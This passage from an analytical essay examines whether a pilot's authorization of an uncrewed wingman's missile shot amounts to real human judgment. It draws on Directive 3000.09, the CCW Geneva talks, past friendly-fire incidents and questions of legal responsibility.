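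*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) divides verification into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the target is legally a military objective, and singling out the object the weapon will hit. A pilot looking at a wingman's request can do some of these tasks, but can't assess reliability from a symbol that doesn't show its sources.

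The last task matters most when a permission covers any target that meets set conditions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that the operator must complete the verification before launching an autonomous weapon. Sari argues that this is impossible, because the duty concerns a particular object and the weapon hasn't yet found one. Sari's reading fits air combat better, since a pilot who authorizes fire in an area at noon can't verify an aircraft that enters it ten minutes later. But it leaves part of the verification to software, so much of the assurance that a person's check would provide has to come from the error rate in testing.

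All these rules protect civilians but do little for the crew of a friendly fighter, who depend on the rules of engagement and on military discipline. The Air Force charged the second F-15 pilot under American military law in 1994.

### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, usually called Directive 3000.09, sets American policy on the subject. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and replaced it with a new version in January 2023. The directive calls a weapon autonomous if, after activation, it can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator. It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one meant to engage only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

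Missiles that lock on to a target after launch can count as semi-autonomous, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). So the AIM-120's final radar search doesn't by itself make a wingman's attack autonomous, but the way the operator uses the weapon can. An American statement to the UN talks, *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), gives the example of a missile that can recognize tanks. The missile is semi-autonomous if the operator identifies one tank and fires at it, but autonomous if the operator sends it to loiter over an area and find its own tank. By the same reasoning, a wingman would go from semi-autonomous to autonomous if its pilot authorized it to attack anything hostile inside a box on the map instead of a single target.

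Most autonomous weapons need a special review by senior officials, while semi-autonomous ones generally don't. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on whether an operator "selected" the target, but it sets no standard for what the operator must know. A pilot who taps a hostile symbol has selected a target, even if the pilot would also have tapped that symbol had it marked a friendly aircraft by mistake, so an endorsement is enough to make the weapon semi-autonomous.

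Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the new version of the directive dropped the word "human" before "operator". This seems to change little because, as Sari notes, the directive still defines an operator as a person.

The directive also requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that this phrase has no formal definition, and that American diplomats said in 2016 that it was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the situation. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) explains that no rule requires a human to be "in the loop" for every attack, although officials often cite one. The Air Force's statement that only a human operator decides on a release is therefore stricter than the directive, and the Air Force could relax it without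 breaking Pentagon policy.

"Specific target groups" is open to interpretation too. The Pentagon's examples include a particular flight of enemy aircraft. Just Security raises the question of whether a drone swarm sent to attack a formation of tanks may hunt for individual tanks nearby if the formation scatters before the swarm arrives. Aircraft scatter much faster than tanks. If a pilot authorizes an attack on a flight of four fighters, and they split up while a friendly jet chases one of them, the wingman's software has to determine which contacts still belong to the group.

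The Department of Defense's 2012 version addressed lost radio links. It required a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform to be designed so that, without communications, it would not attack a target that an authorized person hadn't already selected. That wording rules out new targets, but a wingman could still fire at a target already selected after its pilot could no longer withdraw permission.

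The directive may soon change. A presidential memorandum on military AI gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update it, according to *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, June 8, 2026). That period ended around early September, but it isn't publicly clear what came of the review. Anyone who relies on the 2023 definitions should first check that they still apply.

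### The talks in Geneva

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. On September 4, 2026, the convention's expert group adopted a report with agreed elements for a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, according to the transcript of a preparatory meeting for the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

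According to the group's chair, a group of targets is specific under the report's definition if the people planning or carrying out an attack have determined it themselves, as with a particular formation. If they set a category and the system determines which objects belong to it, the system counts as autonomous. The chair also said that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its main purpose. A wingman that could select its own targets but always requests authorization first might therefore be harder to classify under the Geneva definition than under the American directive, where classification depends on how the operator uses the wingman.

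An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dealt more directly with identification. It called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", understandable interfaces, training in a system's limitations, and measures against automation bias. A draft of the group's final report followed in July 2026. The next month, the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep the July draft's detailed provisions on control and its requirements for realistic testing and reliable identification of targets. Some of the text was cut, and Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had forced the deletion of important paragraphs at the last minute.

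The Review Conference in November did not agree to negotiate a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the United States preferred voluntary norms and Russia argued that existing law was enough. The expert group has two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and states will then decide whether it should be binding. The ICRC (2026) said it regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate.

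The talks have so far placed no new binding duty on the person who authorizes a wingman's shot. A future treaty might not either, if it covers only autonomous weapons and governments don't classify a wingman that requires human authorization for each target as one.

### Who is doing the judging?

The U.S. Air Force presents the authorization as a human decision, and the 2020 U.S. statement credits the operator with identifying the target. The best argument for this view is that a pilot can exercise judgment without measuring the target personally. The pilot knows why the mission is happening, where friendly forces should be, what the enemy did ten minutes ago and how much harm a mistake would do. The pilot can weigh the label against this knowledge and refuse to authorize the shot. Commanders have always relied on other people's reports, and few would deny that a general who never sees the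 enemy still makes decisions.

This is convincing when the context would look different for a friend and an enemy, such as when a friend is flying the return route given in the morning briefing. If a damaged friend is taking a shortcut home, the context could mislead, because an aircraft in an unexpected place seems to confirm a hostile label.

Richard Moyes, who wrote about human control over individual attacks for an expert meeting on autonomous weapons, is more skeptical. His organization, Article 36, has argued that pressing a fire button because a computer indicates a target, without real awareness of the situation, is not human control in any substantial sense. Applied to a wingman, this argument implies that a pilot's power to refuse means little if the pilot has no grounds for refusing. If everything the pilot knows about the target came through the wingman's software, the pilot can't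 detect an error in that software, even with more time to think or a second confirmation button.

That argument is very strong for a pilot who is far behind the wingman and has only the wingman's track. It goes too far if it implies that only a sensor can provide independent evidence. A flight schedule can also provide it, as can a radio call from a crew that recognizes its own position.

Merel Ekelhof, who wrote on the targeting process for the same meeting, looks for human control well before the weapon's release. By the time a request reaches the cockpit, a staff has written the identification criteria, engineers have measured the software's errors, and a controller may have declared the target. These people had days or months and could argue with each other, while the pilot may have 22 seconds. On this view, an investigator who looks only at the pilot's final approval will miss most of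 the judgment. Sari's account of selection as a long narrowing of candidates supports this conclusion.

Of the three views, this one most accurately describes how militaries work. But the people at the start of the process judged kinds of contact, not the particular aircraft the missile hits. An engineer who measured a recognizer's accuracy over thousands of flights can't know that two tracks swapped labels a minute ago. Each person can also assume that someone else checked, as the pilots and controllers did over northern Iraq.

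It helps to ask what each person judged. The staff may have judged what should count as hostile, and the pilot may have judged that an attack was worth a missile, but nobody may have judged whose aircraft it was. In that case, calling the authorization a "human decision" would mislead anyone assessing the system's safety.

### Crewed fighters already fire on other people's tracks

An experienced pilot might object that none of this is new. Crewed fighters already attack tracks received over Link 16, ships fire at targets beyond their own radar's horizon, and pilots drop bombs on coordinates without seeing the target. If those authorizations are acceptable, it seems unfair to demand more from a pilot with an uncrewed wingman.

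The premise is correct, and it means some authorizations from crewed fighters are also endorsements. The commanders of 1991 evidently saw the danger, since they refused to let crews fire on an identification from AWACS alone. Long use of a practice shows that air forces accept it, but doesn't establish what the person firing knew.

A crewed fighter also brings a person, and usually a second radar, within missile range of the target. In a hypothetical case, a network might wrongly label one friendly aircraft in a thousand as hostile, and a pilot near the target might catch half of those errors, leaving one in two thousand at risk of attack. If a wingman fires on the same labels and its distant pilot catches none of the errors, the risk doubles to one in a thousand.

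If its closer position cut wrong labels to one in 2,500, the wingman could also attack fewer friendly aircraft than the crewed fighter, even though the pilot caught none of its errors. An air force could reasonably choose that arrangement, but it should then present the wingman's measured error rate, not the pilot, as the safeguard.

### Four questions about an authorization

An assessor can ask four things about the person who said yes:

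1. Did the person have independent evidence about the target?
2. Did the person know how the system was likely to fail, in general and on that day?
3. Was there time to use this knowledge?
4. Could the person really have waited or refused?

A pilot needs both time and a real option to refuse, because a reason to say no is useless to someone who can't act on it. Independent evidence or knowledge of a fault can each supply that reason, so one of them may be enough. The answers therefore don't simply add up to a score. The option to refuse is only nominal if the software fires when the pilot doesn't answer, or if the pilot has to justify every refusal to a superior but never an authorization.

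Good answers show only that the person was able to judge. To find out whether the person actually judged, an investigator has to ask what would have looked different if the aircraft had been friendly, and whether the person looked at it.

| Case | Independent evidence | Knew the faults | Time | Could wait or refuse | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian airliner, 1988 | Yes, but mixed with another aircraft's data | No | Minutes | Yes, but the crew feared an attack | An attempt at judgment, using wrong data |
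| Black Hawks, 1994 | A brief look | No | Ample | Yes | A judgment, and a bad one |
| Tornado, 2003 | None | No | About a minute | Barely | Endorsement |
| F/A-18C, 2003 | None that was clearly separate | Partly | Very short | Doubtful | Endorsement, or no decision to fire |
| Reaper drone, 2024 | Almost none | Apparently not | Unclear | Apparently yes | Endorsement |
| Super Hornets, 2024 | On the ship, but perhaps not with the captain | Some of the crew did | Short | Yes | Judgment was possible, but failed |

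The pilots who shot down the Black Hawks did better on this test than the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, although the pilots' mistake seems much less excusable. The test measures whether a person had the means to catch an error. The pilots could have made another pass, while the Patriot crew had almost nothing to check the symbol against.

The F/A-18C case depends on which account is right. If the officer meant only to ready the launchers, as Hawley says, nobody decided to fire that missile. In the Super Hornet case, the useful evidence seems to have been spread among people who didn't pass it on. An assessor would need to answer the four questions separately for the captain, his watch team and the admiral's staff.

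The table leaves out the friendly-fire losses of 2026 because too little about them is public. It also leaves out the wingman tests, because nobody had any doubt about what the targets were.

### Who answers for an error that followed procedure?

An uncrewed wingman might request permission to fire at a friendly fighter that its software has labeled hostile. The pilot reads the label, sees nothing on the display that contradicts it, confirms that the rules of engagement allow the shot, and authorizes it in time. The missile kills a friendly crew even though everyone followed procedure.

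That pilot would be hard to convict of anything. War crimes generally require intent or something close to it, and an honest mistake about a target usually isn't enough. Military law can also punish negligence, but a pilot who took every required step has a good defense. Some critics of autonomous weapons call this a responsibility gap. Lawyers dispute whether the gap exists, and Paola Gaeta's paper for the expert meeting calls it "alleged".

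The GGE's December 2025 draft stated that responsibility cannot pass to machines. This rules out blaming the software but doesn't settle which person is responsible. A sensible approach is to look for whoever could have known about the weakness and had the power to fix it. If a library entry fails to distinguish two aircraft, that person might be the engineer who approved the entry or the official who accepted the test results. If the weakness is an ally's old transponders, that person might be the staff officer who knew about them and left them out of the criteria.

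Commanders also answer for the error rates they accept. If software mislabels one in a thousand friendly aircraft as hostile, and wingmen examine 4,000 friendly aircraft during a campaign, the commander should expect about four false hostile labels. If pilots can't catch these errors, someone with authority has accepted about four attacks on friendly aircraft in advance, knowingly or not. Vice Adm. Wikoff partly accepted this kind of responsibility after the Gettysburg shooting when he wrote that he had failed to assess the group's total risk.

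Spreading responsibility this way can leave nobody answerable. The British inquiry into the Tornado listed eight contributing factors, and such a list can make each person's share of the responsibility look small. An air force could prevent this by having one named person sign in advance for each part of the identification that the pilot can't check, as a pilot signs for an aircraft. Those parts are the criteria, the thresholds, the library and the acceptance of the error rate.

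Investigators would need good records. The ICRC wanted states to keep the July 2026 draft's requirement that a weapon's functioning be traceable and explainable. For a wingman, that would mean saving what the pilot saw, where each piece of evidence came from, how old it was, which version of the library the software used, and how long the pilot had to answer. Investigators could then give the same display and briefing to ten other pilots without telling them the outcome. If most of them refuse the shot, the original pilot probably missed something. If all ten authorize it, the procedure is much more likely to be at fault, and disciplining the pilot would do little to protect other friendly crews.

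A government can compensate victims without settling who was at fault. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed on Flight 655, but it did not admit legal liability.
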